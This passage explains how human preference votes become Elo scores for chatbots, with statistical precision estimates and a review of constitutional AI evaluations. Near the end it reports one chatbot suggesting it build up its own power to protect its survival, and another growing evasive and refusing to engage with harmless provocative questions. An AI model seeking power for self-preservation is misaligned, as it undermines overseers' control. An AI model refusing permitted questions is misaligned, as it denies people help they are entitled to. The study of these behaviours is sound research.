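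The curves are much weaker evidence that the constitutional models were safer than the human-feedback model. Both kinds improved, but they began reinforcement learning from different starting points, which could partly explain a steeper or longer decline.

There are also good reasons to distrust the exact numbers. Bai and colleagues warn that the scores may be poorly calibrated because each worker has their own idea of what deserves a 2 or a 3. When Ganguli and colleagues asked three reviewers to rate 1,000 of the conversations again, agreement was low. Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.32 across the reviewers and the original rater. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to a yes or no.

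The original ratings also clustered at 0 and 4. Bai and colleagues trained their predictor to minimise squared error, which pushes its predictions towards the average rating for similar conversations. If half of those conversations were rated 0 and half were rated 4, the best prediction is 2, even though no rater chose 2. A predicted 2 could therefore mean either that the answer was moderately harmful or that raters disagreed about whether it was harmful at all.

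Another difficulty is that crowdworkers rated their own success, which depends on what they were trying to do. Someone who wanted a rude joke and got one might give a 4, while someone who wanted bomb instructions and got half of them might give a 2. Ganguli and colleagues also doubted whether some raters knew enough to judge the answers they got. A rater who doesn't know some chemistry, for example, can't easily tell a working methamphetamine recipe from a made-up one.

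The ratings may be too coarse to show some real differences. Ganguli and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and the crowdworkers' ratings. But when they scored the same conversations with a preference model, larger models trained with human feedback were harder to provoke than smaller ones. This result also calls for some caution, because the researchers had trained those chatbots to score well on the same preference model.

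## From votes to a score, and how precise the score is

Once the raters have finished, the researchers have a vote count for each pair of versions, such as 64 votes for version A and 36 for version B. With only two versions, A's 64% win rate is the whole result. The December 2022 test had 24 versions, which make 276 possible pairs, too many win rates to compare easily. Bai and colleagues therefore summarised the votes as one number per version, the Elo score, named after a system for rating chess players.

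The gap between two scores predicts how often raters will choose one version's answer over the other's:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400))

Here E_A and E_B are the two Elo scores. If they are equal, the exponent is 0, 10^0 is 1, and each version should win half the votes. If A is 100 points ahead, the exponent is −0.25, 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, and A should win 1/1.56 of the votes, or 64 per cent.

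The rival's score has to come first in the subtraction, or the better version gets the lower win rate. In April 2022, Bai and colleagues wrote the exponent only as a difference in scores, without saying which score is subtracted from which.

The formula also runs backwards, from a win rate to a gap:

E_A − E_B = 400 × log10(P / (1 − P))

The fraction P/(1 − P) is the odds. Odds of ten to one correspond to a gap of 400 points.

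| Gap in Elo points | Win rate of the higher-scoring version |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 14 | 52% |
| 35 | 55% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Preference-model scores follow the same rule on a different scale, where one point equals about 174 Elo points. The conversion factor is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10, because Elo uses powers of 10 and preference-model scores use powers of e. Researchers can use it to compare a preference model's prediction with the human result.

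As with preference-model scores, only the differences between scores are meaningful. Adding 1,000 points to every version changes no predicted win rate, so researchers have to choose which version gets a score of zero. In December, Bai and colleagues chose the version from which the constitutional models began reinforcement learning. Helpfulness and harmlessness each have their own arbitrary zero, so a version with 150 points for helpfulness and 100 for harmlessness can't be called more helpful than harmless. A version could also have the highest score in a test where every version was poor.

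### Fitting one score to many win rates

With three or more versions, the scores have to fit several win rates at once. Under the Elo formula, the odds multiply. If B beats A at odds of 3 to 2, and C beats B at 2 to 1, then C should beat A at 3 to 1, or 75 per cent of the time. Real votes rarely match this exactly, so researchers look for the scores that best fit all the win rates together.

The scores are usually estimated by maximum likelihood. For any set of scores, the formula gives a probability for each recorded vote. Multiplying these gives the probability of all the votes, and a computer searches for the scores that make it as large as possible. The formula is called the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Askell and colleagues fitted their 2021 scores this way, with the same calculation they used to train preference models.

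They also published the win rates behind the scores, so it is possible to see how good the compromise was. A fit that gives equal weight to the ten pairs below puts the five models at 0, 108, 172, 288 and 302 points, from smallest to largest. (Askell and colleagues had somewhat more votes on the larger models, so their own scores would differ a little.)

| Pair, by number of parameters | Larger model's actual win rate | Win rate from the fitted scores |
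|---|---|---|
| 800 million over 200 million | 66% | 65% |
| 3 billion over 200 million | 70% | 73% |
| 13 billion over 200 million | 87% | 84% |
| 52 billion over 200 million | 84% | 85% |
| 3 billion over 800 million | 60% | 59% |
| 13 billion over 800 million | 74% | 74% |
| 52 billion over 800 million | 75% | 75% |
| 13 billion over 3 billion | 66% | 66% |
| 52 billion over 3 billion | 66% | 68% |
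| 52 billion over 13 billion | 55% | 52% |

Five scores reproduce ten win rates to within about 3 percentage points. If the 6,000 votes were split equally among the pairs, chance alone would produce errors of about 2 points, so the model fits well here.

In the last row, raters who compared the two largest models directly chose the larger one 55 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 35 points. The fitted gap is only about 13, partly because the 13-billion model did slightly better than the 52-billion one against the smallest model. The fitted gap between two versions depends on their results against all the versions they were compared with, so it can differ from the gap implied by their direct comparison.

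Chess organisations instead adjust scores after every game, since players improve and decline. In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) showed why this is a poor way to score chatbots, which don't change between votes. Under the chess rule, the winner gains K × (1 − its predicted chance of winning) and the loser loses the same amount, where the organiser chooses K. If K is 16 and two models have equal scores, a single vote puts them 16 points apart.

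Boubdir and colleagues simulated 1,000 votes between two models and then shuffled them. When the better model won at least 60 per cent of the time, the order hardly mattered. Near 50 per cent, some orders could leave the worse model ahead, and stable scores required averaging over about 100 orders. Their paper lists Anthropic's studies among those that use Elo scores, but those studies fit the scores by maximum likelihood, which uses all the votes at once, so the order makes no difference.

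### How precise the December scores were

Suppose raters compare two evenly matched versions n times. The observed win rate will typically miss 50 per cent by about 0.5/√n, which is its standard error. With 100 votes that is 5 percentage points. Near an even match, each percentage point is worth about 7 Elo points, so the standard error of the gap is about

347/√n points

When two versions are evenly matched, the standard error of the score gap is 35 points with 100 votes and 11 with 1,000. Halving the error takes four times as many votes. The error is larger when the pair is lopsided. If one version wins 90 per cent of the time, the standard error with 100 votes is 58 points.

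The table below applies this to the December 2022 test. Its error figures are rough estimates based on the number of comparisons, not results from Bai and colleagues' paper. The estimates assume that raters compared all 276 pairs equally often, that the votes were independent and that the versions were fairly evenly matched.

Each pair then has about 37 helpfulness votes, which alone would give a standard error of 57 points. The fit is much more precise because it also uses the votes comparing each version in the pair with the other 22. If A usually beats C, and C usually beats B, that is evidence that A would beat B. An indirect comparison through a third version combines two uncertain results, so it is worth half as much as a direct one. The 22 indirect comparisons are therefore worth 11 sets of direct votes. Adding the direct set makes 12 sets, or about 447 votes.

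| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 10,274 | 8,135 |
| Direct votes for each pair | 37 | 29 |
| Direct votes that the whole fit is worth | 447 | 354 |
| Standard error of a gap | 16 points | 18 points |
| Smallest gap significant at the 5 per cent level | 32 points (54.6%) | 36 points (55.2%) |

Researchers normally treat a gap between two scores as more than chance only if it is at least about twice its standard error. Helpfulness gaps under about 32 points are therefore too small to show which version is better, and the lower-scoring version may well be better.

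The actual allocation of comparisons may differ. For example, if raters mostly compared versions of the same size, score gaps within each size would be more precise than estimated here, and gaps between sizes would be less precise.

If all 24 versions were equally good, about 14 of the 276 gaps between pairs would still pass the 5 per cent test by luck. A steady rise over several successive versions is therefore better evidence of progress than one large step, and the highest score is probably due in part to luck. Testing fewer versions helps a lot. If the same 10,274 votes were divided among three models, the number compared in Anthropic's later test of a constitution drafted with the public, the standard error would fall to about 5 points.

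### Votes from the same conversation

Treating the votes as independent makes the score look more precise than it is, because one rater casts all four or so votes in a conversation. A rater who finds version A's tone irritating in the first answer will probably still find it irritating in the third.

Survey statisticians allow for this with a simple factor:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of votes in a conversation and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0, the votes are unrelated. If ρ is 1, all the votes in a conversation agree, and those after the first add no information. Dividing the number of votes by the factor gives the equivalent number of independent votes. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the factor.

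If ρ is 0.2, a value that is assumed rather than measured, the factor for four votes per conversation is 1.6, and the 10,274 helpfulness votes carry as much information as about 6,400 independent votes. The standard error rises from 16 points to 21, and the smallest significant gap rises from 32 points to 41, which corresponds to a win rate of 55.8 per cent. For harmlessness, the smallest significant gap becomes 46 points. If ρ were 0.5, a helpfulness gap would have to reach 51 points to be significant.

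Votes by the same person are also related from one conversation to the next, and this can matter more because one person may cast hundreds of them. When Bai and colleagues vetted their workers for the April study, roughly 20 people had produced about 80 per cent of the data. If 20 raters each vote 40 times on the same two versions, with a correlation of only 0.05 between one rater's votes, the factor is 2.95 and the 800 votes are worth about 270 independent ones. However many times those 20 people voted, their votes would never be worth more than 400 independent ones, so the researchers would eventually need new raters to make the score more precise.

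### How many comparisons a test needs

A developer planning a test can start from the smallest difference worth finding and work out how many votes it would take. The usual aim is 80 per cent power, meaning that if the difference is real, the test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the 5 per cent level. For two versions that raters compare directly, the number of votes is about

n = ((0.98 + 0.84 × √(P(1 − P))) / (P − 0.5))²

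where P is the better version's true win rate. The last column below uses the factor of 1.6 from the example above.

| True win rate | Elo gap | Independent votes | Votes at four per conversation, if ρ is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | 100 | 100 | 160 |
| 60% | 70 | 190 | 310 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 | 1,250 |
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 | 7,800 |

An afternoon of voting is enough to detect a large improvement. Distinguishing a 52 per cent win rate from an even split takes about 2,000 conversations for a single pair of versions, roughly as many as Bai and colleagues had for the entire harmlessness test. Raters' mistakes push the win rate closer to even, which increases the number of conversations needed.

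Askell and colleagues had this problem in 2021. They compared a model that read a long sample of helpful dialogue before each conversation with one trained to behave the same way. Raters preferred the first model about 53 per cent of the time, which the team called weak evidence. Reliably detecting a preference that small takes about 2,200 votes, but the team had only about 6,000 for all 14 pairs of models in the study.

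### Whether one score per version is enough

These calculations also assume that the Bradley–Terry model is right. The December scores depend heavily on that assumption because, with 24 versions and an even spread of votes, eleven twelfths of the evidence about the gap between any two comes from comparisons with other versions. If the odds for some pairs don't chain together as the model assumes, the fit will give the wrong gap with a misleadingly small error, and 37 direct votes are too few to reveal the problem.

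Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a message, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one or call a tie. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million of its votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Before looking at the votes, they sorted the pairs by how closely the models were related: versions of one model (such as GPT-4 from March and June 2023), different sizes from one generation, less closely related models from the same company, and unrelated models.

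They then added a multiplier, k, to the usual model:

log-odds of A over B = k × (A's score − B's score)

For unrelated pairs, k is 1. For a related pair, a k above 1 means that the votes are more one-sided than the gap in scores implies. After dropping ties, the researchers found a k of 1.37 for versions of one model, 1.26 for different sizes and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A k of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55 per cent to 57 per cent, and one of 70 per cent to 76 per cent.

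For some pairs of models, direct votes differ from what the models' other results predict. Based on their results against the same other models, Llama 3 70B should beat the smaller Llama 3 8B 60.3 per cent of the time, a gap of 73 Elo points. It won 64.7 per cent of their 7,797 direct votes, excluding ties, which is a gap of 105 points. Based on the scores, the preview version of a model called Yi-Large had a 55 per cent chance of beating the ordinary version, but it won 65 per cent of 229 votes.

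The result for versions comes from 17 pairs, and its 95 per cent interval runs from 1.20 to 1.76. A smaller set of votes on newer models from 2025 gave 1.24, with an interval wide enough to include no effect for versions alone. Bakshi and colleagues ruled out some explanations based on launch timing. The site shows new models more often just after launch, but the multiplier rose to 1.64 when they left out each model's first four weeks. Unrelated models that launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99.

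The likely reason is that related models share most of their habits. Suppose a voter dislikes bullet points. When one model uses them and an unrelated one doesn't, that dislike can decide the vote regardless of which answer is more accurate. Two versions of the same model probably both use bullet points, so the dislike cancels out and the vote depends on the few things that differ, such as whether one has the facts right. The slightly better version then wins more consistently. Choice theorists have known about this since at least 1960, when the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out that people choose between two recordings of the same piece of music differently from how they choose between two different pieces.

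Suppose an answer's appeal to a voter is the model's score plus a random part. If the random parts have a correlation of r for two related models and 0 for unrelated ones, then k is about 1/√(1 − r), so a k of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47. In the 2025 data, pairs with more similar wording had more decisive votes, and after the researchers accounted for this similarity, knowing which models were related added almost nothing. In the 2024 data, it still added something. The pattern is directly visible in the votes, but they aren't enough to establish its cause.

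Their variance was also higher than independent votes would produce, at 1.71 times the expected figure in the 2024 data and 1.13 times in the 2025 data. The excess could come from related votes or from faults in the model, so it can't replace a measurement of ρ. It does suggest that the factor of 1.6 above isn't unreasonably large.

### What to do with ties

Voters called a tie in 44 per cent of comparisons between versions of the same model, and in 35 per cent of comparisons between unrelated models. When voters do pick a winner between versions of the same model, their votes are more one-sided than usual. The size of the effect therefore depends on how researchers handle ties.

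| Treatment of ties | k for versions of one model | k for sizes of one generation | k for the same company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Model them as a third outcome | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Count each as half a win for both | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |

The way researchers count ties can change the score considerably. Suppose that in 100 votes between an old and a new version, 44 are ties, 32 go to the new version and 24 go to the old one. If the researchers drop the ties, the new version has won 57 per cent, a lead of 50 Elo points. If they count ties as half wins, it has won 54 per cent, a lead of 28 points. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one of them can't tell that nearly half the votes were ties. Researchers can avoid this by reporting wins, losses and ties separately.

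Raters in the constitutional test had to pick an answer to continue the conversation. If those who saw no difference picked at random, the effect would be much like counting each tie as half a win, and the lower figure of 1.19 is probably the better estimate. If the researchers also left out the weakest preferences, as they did with the April training data, the result would be closer to dropping ties.

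### Reading votes between an old and a new version

A developer who wants to know whether people prefer the new version to the old one should have them compare the two directly. Bakshi and colleagues simulated this decision for 66 pairs of related models, using the multipliers from their own fit. In one method, voters compared only the new version with the old one. In the other, they compared the new version with unrelated models, and the researchers calculated its win rate against the old version from the scores. The table gives the typical error in the win rate for each method, in percentage points.

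| Votes | All between the old and new versions | Spread over unrelated models |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| 300 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 3,000 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

More votes steadily improve the direct estimate. The indirect estimate stays about 2.5 points off however many votes there are, because the scores make closely related versions look more evenly matched than they are.

The alternative, correcting the scores with the multiplier, doesn't carry over well to new models. When Bakshi and colleagues fixed the multipliers using earlier votes and applied them to later releases, the corrections tended to be too large. The best single multiplier for the new releases was about 1.1.

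A direct win rate is limited too, because it exaggerates how far the new version has moved relative to everyone else. The preview of Yi-Large beat its sibling model 65 per cent of the time, which implies a lead of about 108 points, but its lead was only about 35 points when judged by results against all opponents. A developer could truthfully announce the 108-point lead, even though customers choosing between companies would notice only the 35-point difference.

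The problem is probably milder for the December test than for Chatbot Arena, because all 24 versions came from one company and a multiplier that applied equally to every pair would only stretch the whole scale. But some pairs are more alike than the rest, such as neighbouring versions from the same training run. For those pairs, the fitted scores probably understate how often raters would choose one version over the other, though the test had too few direct votes to show this.

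### Scores that average over disagreement

One score per model can also hide differences between voters. If half the voters choose model A 80 per cent of the time and the other half choose model B 80 per cent of the time, the two models have equal scores even though almost nobody is indifferent.

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) looked for such groups in about 89,000 Chatbot Arena votes in 116 languages. Language mattered most. Models near the top of the overall ranking moved by 5 to 14 places on average in rankings for particular language families, and Grok-4, in the overall top five, came last of 52 models among votes in Afro-Asiatic languages such as Arabic. Some groups had as few as 50 votes, so part of this is noise, but scores were spread much more widely in the language groups than in randomly drawn groups of votes.

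They also count 72 per cent of non-tied votes as cancelled, meaning that another voter comparing the same two models chose the other one. The same share would be cancelled if all voters had the same tastes and the better model in each pair won 64 per cent of the time, because in every 100 votes the 36 for the weaker model would cancel 36 of those for the better one. Cancelled votes are normal when models are close, and they don't by themselves show that voters fall into opposing groups.

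### How two votes can change first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top of a ranking. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two (0.003 per cent) made the top two models, both versions of GPT-4 Turbo, change places.

The researchers chose those two votes because they had the most effect on the ranking. In both, one of the GPT-4 Turbo versions had lost to a far weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such upsets strongly influence a maximum-likelihood fit because each vote pulls on a score in proportion to how unexpected the result is. If a model with a 90 per cent chance of winning loses, that loss pulls its score down as hard as nine wins at the same odds push it up. Removing two votes at random would almost never have changed the order.

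The finding reflects the small gap at the top more than it reflects the other 57,475 votes. The top two models were versions of the same model and practically level, but a ranking has to put one of them first. Huang and colleagues found the same problem in basketball, where removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games could change the top-ranked team. On MT-bench, which has 80 carefully written questions, expert judges and only six models, they had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7 per cent, before an early version of Claude replaced GPT-4 in first place.

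## What counts as improvement, and what the tests found

When researchers report that a chatbot has improved, they may mean that the new version beats an earlier version from the same training run, a version trained by a rival method, or a fixed baseline such as the product a company already sells. A version can do well against one of these and badly against the others.

Suppose a constitutional run starts at 0 Elo points for helpfulness and ends at 80. A human-feedback run starts at −150 and ends at 100, and the company's current product scores 130. Raters would choose the final constitutional version over its own starting point 61 per cent of the time, over the final human-feedback version 47 per cent of the time, and over the product 43 per cent of the time. The human-feedback run gained far more, 250 points against 80, mostly because it started from a worse model.

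Measuring progress within a training run helps a developer decide when to stop, but a chatbot can improve steadily throughout a run and still end up poor. A comparison between methods depends on which version represents each one. If a developer picks the best of ten versions from a new method but uses the last version from the old one, the comparison favors the new method, partly because the highest of ten noisy scores is probably too high. A fixed baseline lets a company track its models over several releases. But if raters compare two models only with the baseline, the difference between them has to be estimated indirectly, and Bakshi and colleagues' simulations showed how far off such an estimate can be.

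### When one score rises and the other falls

All three claims are harder to assess when there are two scores. The table shows five versions from an invented training run, in order.

| Version | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Versions that beat it on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2, 3 and 4 |
| 2 | 60 | 90 | None |
| 3 | 100 | 50 | 4 |
| 4 | 120 | 70 | None |
| 5 | 150 | −10 | None |

Raters find version 4 both more helpful and more harmless than version 3, so it is better by any standard that values both qualities. Nobody has a reason to release version 1 or version 3. The remaining versions, 2, 4 and 5, form a Pareto frontier, the set of options that no other option beats on every criterion. Switching from one of these versions to another always trades some of one quality for more of the other.

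Choosing among those three depends on how much weight helpfulness gets relative to harmlessness. Going from version 4 to version 5 gains 30 points of helpfulness and loses 80 of harmlessness, so version 5 is better only if a point of helpfulness is worth more than about 2.7 points of harmlessness. Version 2 is better than version 4 only if a point of harmlessness is worth more than 3 points of helpfulness. Version 4 is the best choice for any weighting in between, which may be why a developer would be comfortable picking it, but the votes don't rule out the other two.

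The votes don't show how to weight helpfulness against harmlessness, because raters judged the two in separate tasks and never chose between a gain in one and a gain in the other. A simple average weights the two scores equally, and there is no particular reason to think that is right.

A sensible weighting would depend on how often people make harmful requests and how much damage a bad answer does. Suppose one conversation in 200 includes a harmful request and each conversation gets one vote. In 10,000 conversations, version 5 would win about 860 more of the ordinary ones than version 4, but about 11 fewer of the harmful ones. Version 5 would then be the better choice unless a harmful case matters at least 76 times as much as an ordinary one. That weight seems too high for a rude joke, but it may be far too low for instructions on making a poison.

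Chance can also put a version on the frontier. Version 2 is there because it scored 20 points higher than version 4 on harmlessness. In a test as noisy as the one in December 2022, a difference that small could easily be luck, and version 4 might really be better on both scales.

A constitution doesn't necessarily supply the weighting. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) argue that a flat list of principles isn't yet a rule for making decisions, because it leaves open how the principles combine. When they changed only how the principles were applied, from an AI judge to a majority vote, the two procedures agreed on 73 per cent of choices.

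### The December 2022 results

Bai and colleagues plotted harmlessness scores against helpfulness scores for their 52-billion-parameter models. Each training run forms a path across the chart, with later versions further towards the helpful end. The helpful-only and human-feedback models show a trade-off between the two qualities. The constitutional models learned to be "less harmful at a given level of helpfulness".

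This claim about a rival method is fairly strong because it compares the versions produced throughout each training run, rather than one version from each. If a developer picks a level of helpfulness that both methods reach and takes the version nearest to it from each run, the constitutional version is more harmless. Within that range, the developer can prefer the constitutional method without deciding how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, but still has to decide this when choosing which constitutional version to release.

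The constitutional models also improved over the training run, ending up more helpful and significantly more harmless than the revision-trained model they started from. Bai and colleagues describe them as doing very well on harmlessness "without a great cost to their helpfulness", acknowledging that they may be somewhat less helpful than models trained with the other methods.

The size of the improvement is harder to state because the scores appear only in charts, and the text of the paper gives no Elo gain for constitutional training. Any precise point gain quoted in a summary was either read off a chart or taken from another source.

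The text does give the order of several pairs of models:

| Pair | More helpful | More harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on revisions, or only pretrained | Fine-tuned on revisions | Fine-tuned on revisions |
| Fine-tuned on revisions, or human-feedback | Human-feedback | Human-feedback |
| Fine-tuned on revisions, or helpful-only | Helpful-only | Fine-tuned on revisions |
| Human-feedback, or helpful-only | Helpful-only | Human-feedback |
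| Constitutional, with or without written reasoning | Without, slightly | With, slightly |

In the second row, raters still preferred the human-feedback model on both scales after the first stage of constitutional training. The constitutional method did better only after reinforcement learning. The earlier result doesn't count against the revisions, because the human-feedback model had already been through reinforcement learning and the other model hadn't. But the favourable result came from the two stages together.

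The constitutional models' curves over training start at zero, while the human-feedback and helpful-only curves start lower, from a plain pretrained model. It is therefore better to compare the heights of the curves than how far each one climbs. The harmlessness curves of the helpful-only and human-feedback models fall late in training, so comparing final versions would favor the constitutional method more than comparing each run's best version.

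The comparison was otherwise well controlled, since all the reinforcement learning runs used the same training prompts and settings. The main doubt is still the instruction to mark down evasive answers, which the human-feedback model had learned to give. Nobody tested the constitutional models against a fixed outside baseline, so the votes don't show how they compared with other companies' chatbots at the time.

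### What written reasoning changed

Bai and colleagues found that the chatbot whose AI judge wrote out its reasoning "seems slightly less helpful but slightly more harmless" than the one trained without written reasoning. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much weight each quality gets. The paper's abstract is more positive, describing written reasoning as a way to improve performance as judged by people.

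Small differences are also hard to trust in this test. The rough estimates in the previous section put the smallest gap that is clearly more than chance at about 32 points for helpfulness and 36 for harmlessness, and a difference described as "slightly" better or worse is probably smaller than that.

Even if the difference is real, the votes can't show whether the reasoning caused it, because the judges also differed in two other ways. The judge that wrote out its reasoning was a helpful-only model, while the other was a plain pretrained one. The researchers also limited the first judge's probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6, but not the second's.

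### Training on one broad principle

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) asked whether a constitution needs to be long. They replaced the long list of principles with one that amounts to "do what's best for humanity", and trained three 175-billion-parameter chatbots. All three started from the same helpful-only model, which had already had 250 steps of reinforcement learning, and trained for another 500 steps on the same prompts. They differed only in the preference model that supplied the reward.

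| Chatbot | AI comparisons behind the reward | Human comparisons behind the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Broad principle alone | 97,706, judged by what is best for humanity | None |
| Broad principle plus helpfulness | The same 97,706 | 97,706 for helpfulness |
| Regular constitutional | 97,706, judged by the 2022 principles | 97,706 for helpfulness |

The three runs share a starting point, which the researchers set to zero, so a version's score is also its gain. This design avoids a problem in the December 2022 comparison.

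Crowdworkers then compared the chatbots in the usual way. The one trained on the broad principle alone became steadily less helpful, unsurprisingly, since nothing in its reward favoured useful answers. After 250 steps it was as harmless as the regular constitutional chatbot, but by the end of the run its harmlessness score had fallen too.

Kundu and colleagues attribute the fall to evasiveness. Their raters, like those in December 2022, were told to prefer the less evasive answer when both were harmless. When asked whether it had a right to its own identity, the chatbot trained on the broad principle alone said it wasn't designed to have opinions on the matter and recommended consulting experts in ethics and philosophy. Raters who repeatedly get such answers to provocative questions will vote for a rival chatbot that engages with the subject and is no more harmful.

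The helpfulness and harmlessness scores in these tests therefore overlap. A chatbot that habitually refuses to discuss things loses votes on both. From the start of the run to step 250, the chatbot became more harmless but less helpful. Between steps 250 and 500, both scores fell, so the version at step 500 was worse than the one at step 250 however the two scores are weighted.

The conclusion changes under the absolute harmfulness score from the December 2022 study, which Kundu and colleagues also used. On this scale, all three chatbots became less harmful throughout training. The chatbot trained on the broad principle alone ended up the least harmful, and the regular constitutional chatbot was the most harmful. If harmlessness means only the absence of harm, the final evasive version is on the frontier, at the end where a developer gives up a great deal of help for a little more safety.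 It is not on the frontier under the raters' criterion.

Adding the human comparisons for helpfulness fixed most of the problem. The chatbot trained on the broad principle plus helpfulness became more helpful and more harmless as training went on. Raters found it about as helpful as the regular constitutional chatbot and nearly as harmless. That is impressive for a single principle, particularly because the AI comparisons came from questions about traits such as a desire for power rather than the usual attempts to provoke toxic or illegal answers.

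The tests don't establish that one broad principle is nearly as good as sixteen specific ones, because the two chatbots' training differed in other ways that may have helped one or the other. Their preference models learned from different questions, and from answers that a 6.4-billion-parameter model wrote in one case and a 175-billion-parameter model in the other. The researchers also rounded the labels to a plain win or loss for the broad principle, but kept them between 0.4 and 0.6 for the regular constitution.

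The near-tie in votes also hid a difference that the researchers cared about. They asked the chatbots 65 questions about subjects such as self-preservation and the pursuit of power. In one answer, the regular constitutional chatbot suggested building up its own power to stop others from taking something essential to its survival. The chatbot trained on the broad principle plus helpfulness said it wouldn't deceive or harm anyone to survive. A preference model trained to recognise such traits gave both broad-principle chatbots much better scores on these questions. These scores came from a model, not from people, but the sample answers plainly differ. Crowdworkers asking for recipes or trying to provoke an insult would have little reason to raise these subjects.

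### A constitution drafted with the public

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) provides the cleanest comparison of two constitutions. The team, which is not the one that removed votes from Chatbot Arena, asked 1,002 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants voted on one another's suggestions through Polis, a website for collecting and comparing opinions, which sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns.

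To avoid simply following the larger group, the researchers multiplied the share of each group that agreed with a statement:

consensus = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

The researchers took statements from the top of this ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cutoff at a consensus of 0.723. A statement supported by 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other scores 0.72, so it would just have missed. After merging duplicates, they had a public constitution of 75 principles. It shares about half its ideas with Anthropic's, but emphasises objectivity and access for people with disabilities more.

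They then trained two chatbots, which they called Public and Standard after their constitutions. Both had the same pretraining, human helpfulness data, prompts, settings, number of training steps and random seeds. A third model, Claude Instant 1.2, served as a fixed baseline. It had extra features for commercial use, so only the comparison between Public and Standard isolates the effect of the constitution.

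Raters compared each pair of models 500 times. The table gives the Elo scores with the baseline at zero.

| | Public | Standard | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 0.0 |
| Harmlessness | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 | 0.0 |

The paper's table labels the second row "Harmfulness", which would make 22 points a bad result for the Standard model. The researchers almost certainly meant harmlessness, with higher scores better, since they treat the row that way in the text. Just after giving the harmlessness scores, they also conclude that people found the Standard model slightly more "helpful", where the word should be "harmless".

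### Whether 22 points is a real difference

Huang and colleagues call the 22-point harmlessness gap "only just statistically significant". With a gap that size, raters would prefer the Standard model's answer 53.2 per cent of the time.

Each pair has 500 direct votes, and the indirect comparison through the third model adds the equivalent of another 250. If the votes are independent, the standard error of a gap based on these 750 effective votes is roughly 347/√750, or 12.7 points. The observed gap is 1.7 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in twelve.

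The paper doesn't define its ±, but the figures are consistent with one standard error for each score. Combining two independent errors of 8.9 gives a standard error for the gap of √(8.9² + 8.9²), or 12.6, which nearly matches the estimate from the votes. If ±8.9 were instead a 95 per cent interval, the gap would have a standard error of about 6.4, which would have required around 1,900 votes per pair. The claim of significance may be based on the two ranges not overlapping, since Standard's runs from 13.1 to 30.9 and Public's from −8.9 to 8.9. But ranges of one standard error can fail to overlap even when the difference between the scores isn't significant.

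Votes from the same conversation are probably related, which weakens the result further. Applying the factor of 1.6 from the previous section raises the standard error to 16 points, and a gap of 22 points would then turn up by chance about one time in six.

Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), an earlier account of the same study, reported "no significant differences" in the Elo scores, which looks more accurate than the later paper's account of them.

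The tests don't show that the two models are equally good. With a standard error of 12.7, the 95 per cent interval for the harmlessness gap runs from about 3 points in Public's favour to 47 in Standard's. That corresponds to a win rate for Standard of between roughly 50 and 57 per cent. If the true gap is 22 points, a test of this size would detect it only about four times in ten. For helpfulness, the interval runs from roughly 23 points in Public's favour to 27 in Standard's. The votes rule out a large difference, but there could still be a smaller one that a developer would care about.

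*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a law paper, overstates a near-tie when it refers to the "equivalent, or even superior, performance of the public model". The human votes don't support "superior", since the Public model scored lower on both scales.

### What the votes missed

The bias results are a better basis for that description. Huang and colleagues ran a benchmark called BBQ, which checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it. For example, a passage might mention a wheelchair user and a jogger and then ask which of them was bad at maths. The only reasonable answer is that you can't tell from the passage. Public was less biased than Standard in all nine categories, including disability and physical appearance, and less biased than Claude Instant 1.2 in six.

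A benchmark can find a difference like this more easily because every model answers the same questions, all about the behaviour being measured. In the human test, raters wrote their own messages. Few would happen to write one that led the model to express a stereotype, and those who did might not notice a small change in how often this happened.

There are also reasons for caution about the benchmark. Public also declined to give opinions on political questions more often than Standard did. A general tendency to avoid committing to an answer would raise a model's score on questions where the right answer is "can't tell", even if nothing else about the model had changed. And because the study had only one finished model per constitution, it can't show how much two models trained on the same constitution would differ.

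Sample answers show that the models behaved differently in ways raters could have noticed. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, Public explained why it was real, while Standard replied that it had no view on controversial claims. When asked for a very scary story about death, Standard wrote one and Public declined, apparently because one of the public's principles favours the "least scary" response. A rater would probably prefer Public in the first case and Standard in the second. If such cases are about equally common, the votes split evenly even though the two chatbots behave differently.

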